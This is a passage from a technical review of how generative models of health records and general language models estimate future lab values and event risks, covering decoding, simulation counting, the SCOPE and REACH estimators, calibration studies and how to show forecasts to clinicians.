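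Much of the apparent failure could therefore come from applying an extreme cutoff to an average. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because 0.506 is still well below 0.60. Bleeding may be impossible to predict from earlier records. The researchers also removed target values more than three standard deviations from the mean and limited the remaining extremes, which may have left the model with few examples of very low haemoglobin.

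The leukocyte results also suggest that averaging is part of the problem. For counts above 11, DT-GPT had an AUC of 0.578, while repeating the last value had an AUC of 0.616, even though its absolute error was 41 per cent higher. Averaging pulls predictions towards the middle, whereas repeated values keep the full spread of real results, including the extremes.

The 30 trajectories could help to separate these explanations. The researchers could use the share of each patient's trajectories below 7.5 as the risk score. If the AUC rose substantially, the cut-off had discarded information in the model's predictions. If it stayed near 0.5, the model could not distinguish patients at risk from the others.

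DT-GPT's forecasts also matched the overall distribution of real results better than those of any other model in the study. The study measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is insensitive to rare events. A model that never predicted the lowest 1.2 per cent of results, but matched the real distribution everywhere else, would have a distance of only 0.012.

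### Newer models that sample values

Several 2026 models also predict laboratory values by simulating a patient's future. Nagarathnam and colleagues tested Epic's model on cholesterol and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) 60 to 120 days after a change in treatment. They generated 64 simulations per patient, discarded those that didn't cover the whole period, and sampled a value from each predicted bin.

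The new model's mean absolute error was lower than the previous model's by 18 per cent for LDL cholesterol, 29 per cent for total cholesterol, 32 per cent for HbA1c and 46 per cent for HDL cholesterol. It is also four times as large, reads longer records and has 30 bins for each test instead of 10, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

The narrower bins probably helped, because sampling within a bin adds error even when the model chooses the right bin. If the true result is equally likely to be anywhere in a bin of width $w$, a random draw from that bin has an expected absolute error of $w/3$, compared with $w/4$ for the midpoint.

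Discarding incomplete simulations could also distort the predictions. A simulation with many events reaches the 4,000-token limit sooner, so the discarded simulations may be those in which the patient is sicker. For length of stay, the same researchers report the median of the simulations, which is a suitable choice because they score the predictions by absolute error.

In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) used much finer bins. Their model, trained on records from the University of Tokyo Hospital, chooses each laboratory value from 601 percentiles. The steps are about 1.3 percentile points wide near the median and 0.05 near the 1st percentile, so the model can distinguish between extreme results. Each percentile corresponds to a value that occurred in the training data, which gives the output a realistic number of decimal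 places.

Akagi and colleagues simulated the next seven days 256 times for each of 103,579 points in patients' hospital stays. Each set of simulations took about eight seconds. The overall distributions of 85 common tests were close to the real ones, with a median Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.018, compared with 0.040 for values drawn from the previous year's records. The simulations also reproduced the correlations between tests, which matter for decisions that depend on potassium and creatinine together. The researchers noticed that the simulations slightly overestimated abnormal results.

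A close match between overall distributions is weak evidence that the predictions for individual patients are accurate. Swapping two patients' simulated potassium values would leave the overall distribution unchanged but could make both predictions wrong. A better test would check whether patients' real results fall within the range of their own 256 simulations as often as they should. Akagi and colleagues did this for the length of the simulated timelines, and the share that fell within the range differed from its target by an average of 1.8 percentage points over seven days.

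Both teams accounted for the delay between taking a sample and reporting its result. If a nurse takes blood at 6 a.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 8, a forecast made at 7 must not use it. Akagi and colleagues removed results that the laboratory had not reported by the time of the prediction. Nagarathnam and colleagues now record the collection of the sample and the result as separate events. Without such a step, a model can look more accurate when tested on old records than it would be on a ward.

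### Models with a numeric output

Other recent models neither write numbers as text nor choose bins. Kan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PatientWM*, describe a model that predicts a correction to the last measured value:

$$\hat{r}_{t+1} = r_t + g_t\,\Delta_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the last value, $\Delta_t$ is the predicted change, and $g_t$ controls how much of that change to apply. When $g_t$ is zero, the model repeats the last value, which is a sensible starting point because it is often hard to beat over short periods.

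In MIMIC-IV, the model's error was 2 per cent lower than that of the best competing model at six hours and 13 per cent lower at 96 hours. For forecasts of several steps, Kan and colleagues gave the model the treatments that clinicians ordered during the forecast period, which nobody on a real ward would know in advance. The model also returns a single number, so a clinician can't tell from the output how uncertain the prediction is.

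Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, present NORMA, which produces intervals from a patient's age, sex and earlier results for one test. One version predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the other is trained with the pinball loss to predict five quantiles. Both versions use the middle 95 per cent of the distribution as the interval.

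On 30 common blood tests, the quantile version had a mean absolute error of 5.9, compared with 6.0 for the bell-curve version and 7.3 for repeating the last value. However, the model's input includes a label that marks the future result as low, normal or high. If the researchers supplied the true label in this comparison, the model had information about the answer that was not used in repeating the last value.

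The two versions differed more in their intervals. When the researchers doubled the variability of a patient's earlier results, the quantile version's intervals became about twice as wide, while the bell-curve version's hardly changed. A clinician would want the intervals to widen, because a patient's next potassium result is harder to predict when the earlier ones have varied widely.

Shah and colleagues designed NORMA to set a personal normal range, so its intervals assume that the next result will be normal. They are not forecasts of what will happen. For the potassium patient, such an interval would ignore the 38 per cent chance of a result above 5.0, which is roughly the upper limit of normal. A forecast would have to combine the three possible labels according to their probabilities:

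$$P(y) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,P(y \mid s)$$

where $s$ is low, normal or high. That requires another model, or another output, to predict $P(s)$.

The study still allows a rough check of coverage. If the intervals were right, they would contain about 95 per cent of results in the normal range. They contained about 88 per cent in an Israeli health system, 91 per cent in American intensive care and 86 per cent among Korean surgical patients. None of these patients were in the training data, so differences between hospitals may explain part of the shortfall. A hospital could correct it with the conformal method described earlier.

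Shah and colleagues also compared how much each test's results vary within one person and between people. Within-person variation was small for the average size of red blood cells, so a patient's own history is very informative. For potassium, sodium and glucose, it was nearly as large as the variation between people, so past values are less useful for predicting future ones.

### Comparison with the error allowed to laboratories

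Laboratory measurements also contain errors. In the United States, outside organisations regularly send laboratories samples to measure, then compare the results with target values. The federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) rules set the largest acceptable difference for each test. The table compares the limits in force since January 2025 with LabTOP's average errors in eICU and HiRID, converted to the same units. The MIMIC-IV figure for potassium is too unstable to use because the average error over three training runs was 0.84 ± 1.08 mmol/L.

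| Test | Average error, eICU | Average error, HiRID | CLIA limit for one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Chloride | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Haemoglobin | 8.0% | 5.9% | 4% |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.2 or 10%, whichever is larger |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 22.5 | 23.1 | 6 or 8%, whichever is larger |

The limit applies to each result, so a model whose average error is close to the limit will often exceed it. If LabTOP's errors in eICU follow a bell curve, about 45 per cent of its potassium predictions are off by more than the limit of 0.3 mmol/L, and about 15 per cent of its sodium predictions are off by more than the limit of 4 mmol/L. A laboratory normally has to get at least four of five samples within the limit in each round of testing. A laboratory with these error rates would fail about three rounds in four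 for potassium and one in six for sodium.

The comparison puts LabTOP at a disadvantage because a laboratory measures a sample it already has, whereas LabTOP has to predict how the patient has changed since the last test. The measured result treated as the true value also contains some error, which adds to the model's apparent error.

In other respects, the comparison makes the model look better than it is. Sodium and chloride vary little in percentage terms, so even a rough guess is often within the limit. The averages also combine normal and abnormal results, although LabTOP's normalised error on MIMIC-IV was about 65 per cent larger for abnormal results.

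These errors cover only tests that a clinician chose to order, so the model's accuracy at other times is unknown. This matters for any plan to replace blood tests with predictions. Average digit entropy, which Im and colleagues propose for deciding when to order a real test, is unreliable for the reasons given earlier.

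## Estimating the probability of a clinical event

Doctors often need the probability of an event, such as a death or a transfusion, more than a predicted laboratory value. Some models of hospital records estimate this probability by simulating a patient's future many times and counting how often the event occurs. A general-purpose language model can instead state a percentage, or a user can ask it whether the event will occur and read the probability it gives to the word "yes".

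### Why a greedy trajectory misses likely events

Suppose a model writes a patient's future in 50 steps, and at each step gives a 2 per cent chance that the next token records a bleed. As long as some other token is more probable, greedy decoding never writes the bleed. But the patient has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through all 50 steps without one, so the total risk is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64$$

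Searching for the most probable whole trajectory doesn't help. If each step has only two options, bleed or no bleed, the trajectory without a bleed has a probability of 0.36, while a trajectory that ends with a bleed at one particular step has a probability of at most 0.02. The most probable trajectory therefore has no bleed, even though the patient's probability of bleeding is 0.64.

Greedy decoding also can't rank patients by risk. It predicts the same bleed-free future for a patient with a 0.01 per cent chance of a bleed at each step, or 0.5 per cent in total, as for one with a total risk of 64 per cent. Averaging can hide events too. DT-GPT's averaged forecasts missed nearly all the very low haemoglobin results.

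*Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer* describes forecasting from health records as repeatedly predicting the most probable next event. Taken literally, this is greedy decoding, which would miss most events that are unlikely at any one moment.

Low temperatures have nearly the same effect. With two options per step, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of a bleed at each step from 2 to 0.04 per cent, so the total risk falls from 64 to 2 per cent. A top-p threshold of 0.95 removes the bleed from the options altogether. This is another reason to sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

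### Counting simulated trajectories

The usual method is to sample $n$ trajectories and count the number $k$ that contain the event. This gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the risk, with a standard error that depends on the model's true probability $p$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n} \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the bleed, 100 trajectories give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 95 per cent of estimates would fall between about 54 and 73 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trajectories.

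Akagi and colleagues ran 256 simulations for each prediction, so the standard error of each estimated risk is at most about 3 percentage points. They tested these estimates on eight events: discharge, death in hospital, two kinds of transfusion, treatment for a resistant infection, low sodium, low potassium and a low neutrophil count. The ratio of observed to predicted cases was close to 1 for all eight events, over periods from one to seven days.

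A model that gave every patient the average risk would also pass that test, but the simulations ranked patients better than chance for every event, often by a wide margin.

If the model gives a bleed a 2 per cent chance at each step but the true chance is 1 per cent, even a million simulations from the model would put the total risk at 64 per cent, when it is actually 39 per cent.

### Comet's 78 tasks

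Comet, one of the models that represent laboratory results as bins, is the largest test of this approach. Its developers trained it on the records of 118 million patients from the Epic Cosmos database. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, the model reads a patient's record up to a chosen moment and generates 20 to 80 possible futures, depending on the task, at a temperature of 1.

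Each simulation stops after a fixed number of tokens, so some end before the period of interest does. Comet's formula leaves out a simulation that stops early without the event:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{simulations with the event in time}}{\text{simulations with the event in time} + \text{simulations that finish without it}}$$

Suppose that 30 of 80 simulations contain a stroke within three years, 40 reach the end of the period without one, and 10 run out of tokens. Leaving out the unfinished simulations gives an estimate of 30/70, or 43 per cent. This assumes that they would have contained a stroke as often as the others. As with Epic's newer model, the unfinished simulations may be those in which the patient is sicker, which would make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because those simulations had already covered part of the period without a stroke.

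The developers compared Comet on 78 tasks with models trained separately for each task on up to 5 million patient histories. Comet had no task-specific training, but its largest version generally matched or beat the specialised models. The results for predicting events varied with the type of event.

| Tasks | Largest Comet model against the best specialised model, by AUC |
|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | Better on most |
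| Complications of high blood pressure | As good or better on 6 of 10 |
| Complications of high cholesterol | Worse on every diagnosis |
| Acute episodes of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a disease in the general population | Better on 1 of 6 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Better, at 0.770 against 0.717 |

For first diagnoses, fewer than 1.5 per cent of patients developed each disease, and the developers ran 60 simulations per patient. With so few simulations, a patient with a 1 per cent risk and a patient with a 0.1 per cent risk would both get a count of zero about half the time. Such ties lower the AUC, which depends on the ranking of all patients. They do less harm to the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the patients at the top of the ranking. Comet did better than the specialised models on all six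 diseases by that measure.

The developers also suspect that they ran too few simulations. On the tasks where they varied the number, most of the gains levelled off at around 64, but results for first diagnoses were especially sensitive to the number used.

A small number of simulations also makes a fixed threshold unreliable. In one test, the developers ran 40 simulations per patient and flagged a diagnosis if it appeared in at least four, which corresponds to a risk of at least 10 per cent. A patient whose risk under the model is 5 per cent would reach four about 14 per cent of the time, while one whose risk is exactly 10 per cent would have fewer than four about 42 per cent of the time. Flagging still worked well on average. For each of nine diseases of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, Comet flagged the correct disease most often among patients who turned out to have it.

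Comet's probabilities for the number of office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions in the next year were well calibrated. This is encouraging for its estimates of disease risk, but those need to be tested separately. The developers didn't check calibration within particular groups of patients.

### ETHOS and Delphi-2M

ETHOS, an earlier model, also simulates patients' futures. According to *Clin-JEPA*, ETHOS generates a continuation of the patient's timeline from codes, ranges of values and time intervals, and an extension called ARES estimates a risk as the share of continuations that contain the event. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* presents the combined system as an alternative to hospital early-warning scores, which rely on fixed thresholds.

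Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, reproduced ETHOS-ARES with 100 timelines per patient and obtained AUCs of 0.925 for death in hospital and 0.924 for admission to intensive care. They estimated that the original software would take more than 1,500 hours of A100 GPU time to generate the 4.3 million timelines for one task. Their own version, which reused earlier calculations, took 165 hours.

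They also noticed that the original software left dropout on during simulation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network, and developers normally use it only in training. The simulations therefore contained some randomness that didn't come from the token probabilities.

Delphi-2M can estimate a risk without simulating anything. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. For each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death, it gives a rate per day. If a rate $\lambda$ stayed constant and nothing else could happen, the probability of the event within time $t$ would be

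$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

A dementia rate of 2 per cent a year would give a ten-year risk of 18 per cent. But some people die before they can develop dementia. With a death rate $\mu$, the risk becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\right)$$

which is 14 per cent if the death rate is 5 per cent a year. Real rates also change with age and with each new diagnosis, so over long periods it is easier to simulate. Delphi-2M can do this too, by drawing the next event and the time until it happens.

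Delphi-2M's average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Its predicted rates closely matched the observed ones within five-year age groups. On Danish records, without retraining, its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later UK data. HbA1c, a single blood marker, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

Shmatko and colleagues also simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 people. In the first year, 17 per cent of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, less than 14 per cent were correct. The simulated disease rates across the whole group at ages 70 to 75 were nevertheless close to the real ones.

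Some of Delphi-2M's predictions reflect how the UK Biobank collected its data. The Biobank has no hospital records for some participants, and the model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital record as in people with none. Some of that difference is probably real, because people who go to hospital are sicker, but a person whose hospital records are missing will also look healthier than they are.

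### Errors that more simulations can't fix

In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that sampling noise can shrink while a model's own errors remain. They simulated 14 days in intensive care 16 times for each of 670 patients. Using 16 simulations per patient instead of one cut the sampling error to a quarter, as expected from the standard error formula.

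| Event within 14 days | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of breathing support | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Start of circulatory support | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Discharge alive from intensive care | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Death in intensive care | 5.3% | 7.6% |

A hospital that used these simulations to plan its supply of ventilators would overestimate the number of patients who start breathing support by about 50%. The simulated length of stay was much closer, averaging 2.9 days compared with 2.8 in the real records, so accuracy on one outcome doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. The simulations also drifted further from the real records as they grew longer, because the model predicts each event from a history that includes the events it has already simulated.

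Recalibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities using patients with known outcomes, worked well for direct questions about a fixed outcome and period. Across 24 such questions, the median calibration slope after recalibration was 0.99, where 1 means that predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together. The simulations in the table also used recalibrated probabilities but still overestimated organ support. A hospital should therefore compare the final simulated risk of each event with how often the event occurred, even if the individual steps seem well calibrated.

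### Why counting fails for rare events

With 100 simulations, the only possible risk estimates are 0, 1, 2 per cent and so on. Solo and colleagues consider an event that happens to one patient in 10,000, and compare an average patient with one at ten times that risk. With 100 simulations each, the high-risk patient gets the higher estimate only 9.4 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases, both estimates are zero.

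If an event occurs in none of 100 simulations, the model's probability for it could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so a count of zero is not reassuring when the event is dangerous. Estimating a risk of one in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that risk would take about 100,000 simulations.

Counting wastes most of the information in each simulation. The model calculates a probability for the event at every step, but the count records only whether the event happened. Solo and colleagues propose two estimates that use those probabilities.

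### SCOPE adds the probabilities

SCOPE, which stands for Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates, works as follows:

1. Generate a trajectory in the usual way.
2. At each step $t$, record the probability $p_t$ that the next token is the event.
3. Add up these probabilities until the event occurs or the period ends.
4. Repeat for more trajectories and average the sums.

In the bleeding example, a trajectory without a bleed scores 50 × 0.02 = 1.0, while one with a bleed at the tenth step scores 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The average over all trajectories is still the correct 0.64, even though the trajectory without the event has the higher score.

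The proof compares the two methods one step at a time. Counting adds 1 if the event occurs at a step and 0 if it doesn't. The average of those ones and zeros, given everything that has happened so far, is $p_t$, which is what SCOPE adds. The expected totals are therefore equal, so SCOPE is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals the model's true probability.

SCOPE needs no extra simulation, and the same trajectories can be used for any number of events. With 100 trajectories in the bleeding example, it reduces the standard error from 4.8 to 3.6 percentage points.

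However, the sum can exceed 1. If the period had 60 steps instead of 50, a trajectory without a bleed would score 1.2. Capping the score at 1 would make it a valid probability but could bias the average. SCOPE can also be noisier than counting. If the event is getting heads within three coin tosses, the variance per trajectory is 0.17 for SCOPE and 0.11 for counting. Solo and colleagues add a first step that usually ends the trajectory before any toss, and show that SCOPE can be noisier even when the event is rare.

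### REACH removes the event from the simulation

REACH, or Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards, takes a different approach:

1. Before drawing each token, record the event's probability $p_t$.
2. Set that probability to zero, rescale the others to add up to 1, and draw the next token from them.
3. Continue to the end of the period, which produces a trajectory without the event.
4. Calculate the probability that the event would have occurred at least once along the way:

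$$R = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

5. Repeat for more trajectories and average the results.

In the bleeding example, every trajectory gives $1 - 0.98^{50}$, so a single one is enough to get exactly 0.64.

To see why REACH is unbiased, take one trajectory $x$ without the event, and let $a_t$ be the model's original probability for its token at step $t$. Blocking the event raises that probability to $a_t/(1-p_t)$. The average of $\prod_t(1-p_t)$ over all the blocked trajectories is therefore

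$$\sum_x \left(\prod_t \frac{a_t}{1-p_t}\right)\prod_t (1-p_t) = \sum_x \prod_t a_t = P(\text{no event})$$

The factors cancel and leave the original probability of each trajectory without the event. Subtracting the total from 1 gives the risk.

REACH is also never noisier than counting. Counting is equivalent to generating a blocked trajectory, tossing a weighted coin at each step, and recording whether any toss produced the event. REACH replaces the tosses with the exact probability that at least one would have succeeded, which removes their randomness. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. The variance of a single count splits into two parts:

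$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(R) + E[R(1-R)]$$

REACH keeps the first part and removes the second, which Solo and colleagues call spontaneity. Suppose half of a patient's trajectories lead to a risk of 0.9 and the other half to a risk of 0.1. The variance of a count is then 0.25, and REACH removes 0.09 of it, leaving 0.16. If the two risks were 0.99 and 0.01, REACH would remove only about 0.01, because the rest of the trajectory would almost determine whether the event occurs.

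The researchers also prove that REACH never has a higher variance than SCOPE. They rewrite $R$ as the SCOPE sum, with each $p_t$ multiplied by the chance of reaching that step without the event. These weights are never above 1, and they keep the total from exceeding 1.

The disadvantage is that each event needs its own blocked trajectories. A hospital can reuse every ordinary trajectory that doesn't contain the event, and has to regenerate the others only from just before the event. This adds little work for rare events, for which counting works worst.

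### Savings on eleven outcomes

Solo and colleagues trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, and another on records from the University of Chicago. Each model was given the records from the first 24 hours of a patient's stay and generated 100 trajectories up to discharge. They then measured how many tokens each method needed to stay within 0.01 of the AUC from counting over all 100 trajectories. The table shows how many times fewer tokens SCOPE and REACH needed than counting did.

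| Outcome | SCOPE, MIMIC-IV | REACH, MIMIC-IV | SCOPE, Chicago | REACH, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe high sodium | 85.0 | 83.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Profound low potassium | 85.0 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 |
| Profound low sodium | 42.5 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Death in hospital | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Low blood sugar | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Severe high potassium | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
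| Anaemia | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Confusion | 1.1 | 1.4 | Not available | Not available |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Admission to intensive care | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Fast heart rate | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The median saving, between 2.5-fold and 3.4-fold, is a better guide to a typical outcome than the 85-fold saving. The largest figures are also uncertain. For severe high sodium in Chicago, the 95 per cent interval for SCOPE's saving ran from 0.8-fold to 80-fold.

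SCOPE and REACH gave little or no benefit in predicting admission to intensive care. The researchers explain that clinicians decide on admission and that earlier tokens usually signal the decision, so little uncertainty remains for REACH to remove. Their reproduction of ETHOS gave a similar result. For death in hospital, 11 SCOPE or 10 REACH timelines matched 100 counted ones, but for admission to intensive care it took 89 SCOPE or 82 REACH timelines.

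A hospital that monitors many outcomes at once would do best to use SCOPE for most of them and REACH for a few important ones. For all 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, REACH took slightly more total computation than counting.

Both methods need a single token that marks the event. A model that writes potassium in digits has no token for "above 6.0", so its developers would have to add one to the training records whenever a result crossed that level. Both methods also estimate the same quantity as counting does, so they make the model's risk estimate more precise but don't correct errors in the model.

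### Asking a general language model for a risk

In the models above, a token stands for a clinical event, and training teaches the model how often that event follows similar histories. But a general-purpose language model has mostly learned from ordinary text. If someone asks it whether a patient has sepsis, the probability of the token "yes" measures how likely the model is to answer yes, which may differ from the share of similar patients who have sepsis.

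Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* and concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". A pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a diagnostic test result is known. They used the records of 660 hospital patients whose diagnoses physicians had confirmed by reading the charts. Of these patients, 43 per cent had sepsis, 16 per cent had an abnormal heart rhythm and 11 per cent had heart failure.

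The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. In one method, they asked a yes-or-no question and used the token probabilities of the two answers. In another, they asked for a percentage. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the original data.

The average AUC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages, so neither was better than chance. The token probabilities were between 0.323 and 0.337 whatever the patient's condition. XGBoost did better on all three diagnoses.

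Calibration error alone would not have revealed this failure. For sepsis, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.07 for token probabilities and 0.09 for XGBoost. A prediction of about 0.33 for every patient is not far from the overall rate of 43 per cent, but it does not distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who do not. For heart failure, which was rarer, the error of the token probabilities was higher, between 0.21 and 0.25.

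The stated percentages were also unstable. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the patient's sex was added to the basic description, a far larger change than that one detail could justify.

XGBoost had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from other patients in the same group, while the language models had no examples. When the researchers trained XGBoost on the language models' internal representations of the same records, it predicted sepsis almost as well as XGBoost trained on the original data. The representations therefore contained useful information about the patients that didn't show in the models' answers. Both language models are also old, so the results are a reason for caution about the method, but they don't show what current models can do.

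### When a token probability can become a risk

Training on real outcomes can turn the probability of "yes" into a proper risk estimate. Suppose a share $r$ of patients with similar records develop sepsis, and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$. The expected training loss is

$$-r\ln q - (1-r)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = r$. With enough patients, the model therefore learns to give "yes" the observed frequency.

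*TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts risks from intensive-care records, points out that the records contain outcomes but no true probabilities, so the model has no correct percentage to learn to write. Training it to write 100 for patients who had the event and 0 for the rest would only teach it to state extremes. The paper uses token probabilities as its risk scores in a preliminary comparison. It cites a 2024 study of six open models and five medical datasets, in which token probabilities separated patients better than stated percentages did. The difference was larger for smaller models and for datasets where one outcome was much rarer than the other.

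Token probabilities can also help distinguish a model's correct answers to medical exam questions from its wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States licensing examination. The models' stated confidence was typically 90 to 100 out of 100, whether or not the answer was right. The token probability of the chosen answer separated correct answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all nine models. For GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.87 with token probability and about 0.7 with stated confidence.

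For a patient with a 20 per cent risk of sepsis, the ideal model would give "yes" a probability of 0.2, whereas it would give the one correct answer to an examination question a probability of 1. A model trained to choose the best answer may put nearly all its probability on "no" for that patient. That answer would be right for four out of five such patients, but the model would be useless to a doctor who treats any patient with a risk above 10 per cent.

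### A hundred answers to the same question

When a model runs many simulations, the share in which the event occurs estimates the risk. If the model is asked for a percentage instead, each answer is already an estimate of the risk, and the spread of repeated answers shows only how much the model's wording varies.

An early comparison with clinicians shows that answers can agree closely and still be inaccurate. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five short cases, 100 times each at a temperature of 1, and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians. The table gives the range of the middle half of the answers.

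| Estimate | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 69–78% | 75–90% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive test | 46–65% | 92–95% | 90–100% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 7–8% | 30–80% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, after a positive test | 2–11% | 65–70% | 50–90% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8% | 90–95% | 30–95% |
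| Hypothetical disease, after a positive test | 2% | 2% | 95–100% |

GPT-4's answers for breast cancer were close together and correct, while its answers for urinary infection were almost as close together but wrong by more than 80 percentage points. The question presented the second case as an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine and no symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's answers did not reflect it, so repeating the question produced the same mistake.

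In the pneumonia case, GPT-4 seems to have overestimated both the initial risk and the strength of the test. A positive test multiplies the odds of a disease (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) by a fixed factor. The reference values imply a factor of about 2.6, while GPT-4's median answers, 72 per cent before the test and 95 per cent after it, imply a factor of about 7.

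GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than the clinicians' both before the test and after a negative result, in every case where such estimates were available. For pneumonia before the test, the average error was 39.5 percentage points for GPT-4 and 47.3 for the clinicians. GPT-4's estimates may still be too inaccurate to guide treatment.

Newer studies also find consistency without accuracy, though they test how models put probabilities into words rather than how they estimate a patient's risk. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examines the probabilities that models attach to terms such as "unlikely". It found that a model's consistency was only loosely related to its accuracy, and that using a larger model or asking for an explanation did not reliably correct inflated probabilities.

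A specialised model could supply the number instead. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a general language model could call a model like Delphi-2M to make its answers more accurate. The general model would still have to put the result into words, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models did this consistently but inaccurately, even when a statistical method supplied the probability. A hospital that combines the two should therefore show the calculated risk next to any explanation the language model writes.

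## Presenting a predicted value to a clinician

On a hospital screen, "potassium 5.2 mmol/L" normally means that a laboratory measured a blood sample. A model's forecast for tomorrow morning would look the same if it were displayed that way. A doctor who sees only the number can't tell which decoding method produced it or how uncertain it is.

The decimal place also makes the prediction look more precise than it is. A model that writes digits produces 5.2 instead of 5 because the results in its training data have one decimal place. A reader could reasonably take 5.2 to mean between 5.15 and 5.25, but the potassium distribution has a standard deviation of 0.67. Rounding to 5 would remove the false precision but would not reduce the error.

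Clinicians then use treatment thresholds to decide how to act on the number. Suppose the hospital's software shows any potassium above 5.0 in red. It would show the greedy prediction of 5.2 in red but not the median of the same distribution, 4.0, so the developer's choice of decoding method determines whether a nurse calls a doctor. The doctor might stop a potassium supplement or prescribe a drug that lowers potassium, although the model gives a 55 per cent chance that the level will be 4.0 or lower.

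A clinician who sees only the predicted number also can't tell how uncertain the model is. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Greedy decoding has this problem because it returns one number whether that number has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

### Three displays of one prediction

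| Display | What a clinician can do with it |
|---|---|
| Potassium 5.2 mmol/L | Compare it with the limit of 5.0 and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the patient needs treatment |
| Predicted potassium for 6 a.m. tomorrow: median 4.0 mmol/L, 10th to 90th percentile 3.8 to 5.4 | See that a normal result is more likely than not and that a high one is plausible |
| The same, with "38% chance of exceeding 5.0" | Decide whether the risk is large enough to justify a particular action |

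The doctor needs the probability of a high level as well as the predicted value of 5.2, because different actions are justified at different levels of risk, and 5.2 alone doesn't give the risk. An early blood test does little harm. If missing a high level is four times as bad as testing unnecessarily, the threshold is 20 per cent, as in the earlier alarm example, so a 38 per cent risk justifies the test. A drug that lowers potassium could harm a patient whose level is normal. If treating unnecessarily is twice as bad as making a patient with a high level wait a few hours for a result, the threshold is 67 per cent, and the doctor should wait.

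The range needs a careful label. Because results come in steps of 0.1, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains 95 per cent of the probability in this example, not 80. For this patient, it would be better to show the two separate ranges recommended earlier, each with its probability.

Clinicians seem to like seeing a summary of the competing options when the uncertainty lies in the patient's situation. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked them what an uncertain AI prescribing system should show in two scenarios. In the scenario with that kind of uncertainty, 71.0 per cent preferred the summary and 15.3 per cent preferred no recommendation. When the uncertainty came from gaps in the system's own knowledge, only 36.9 per cent wanted the summary and 46.9 per cent wanted no recommendation. These are stated preferences, so they don't show which display leads to better decisions.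 A developer would also find it hard to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, because a model's token probabilities don't show whether the patient is unlike those in its training data.

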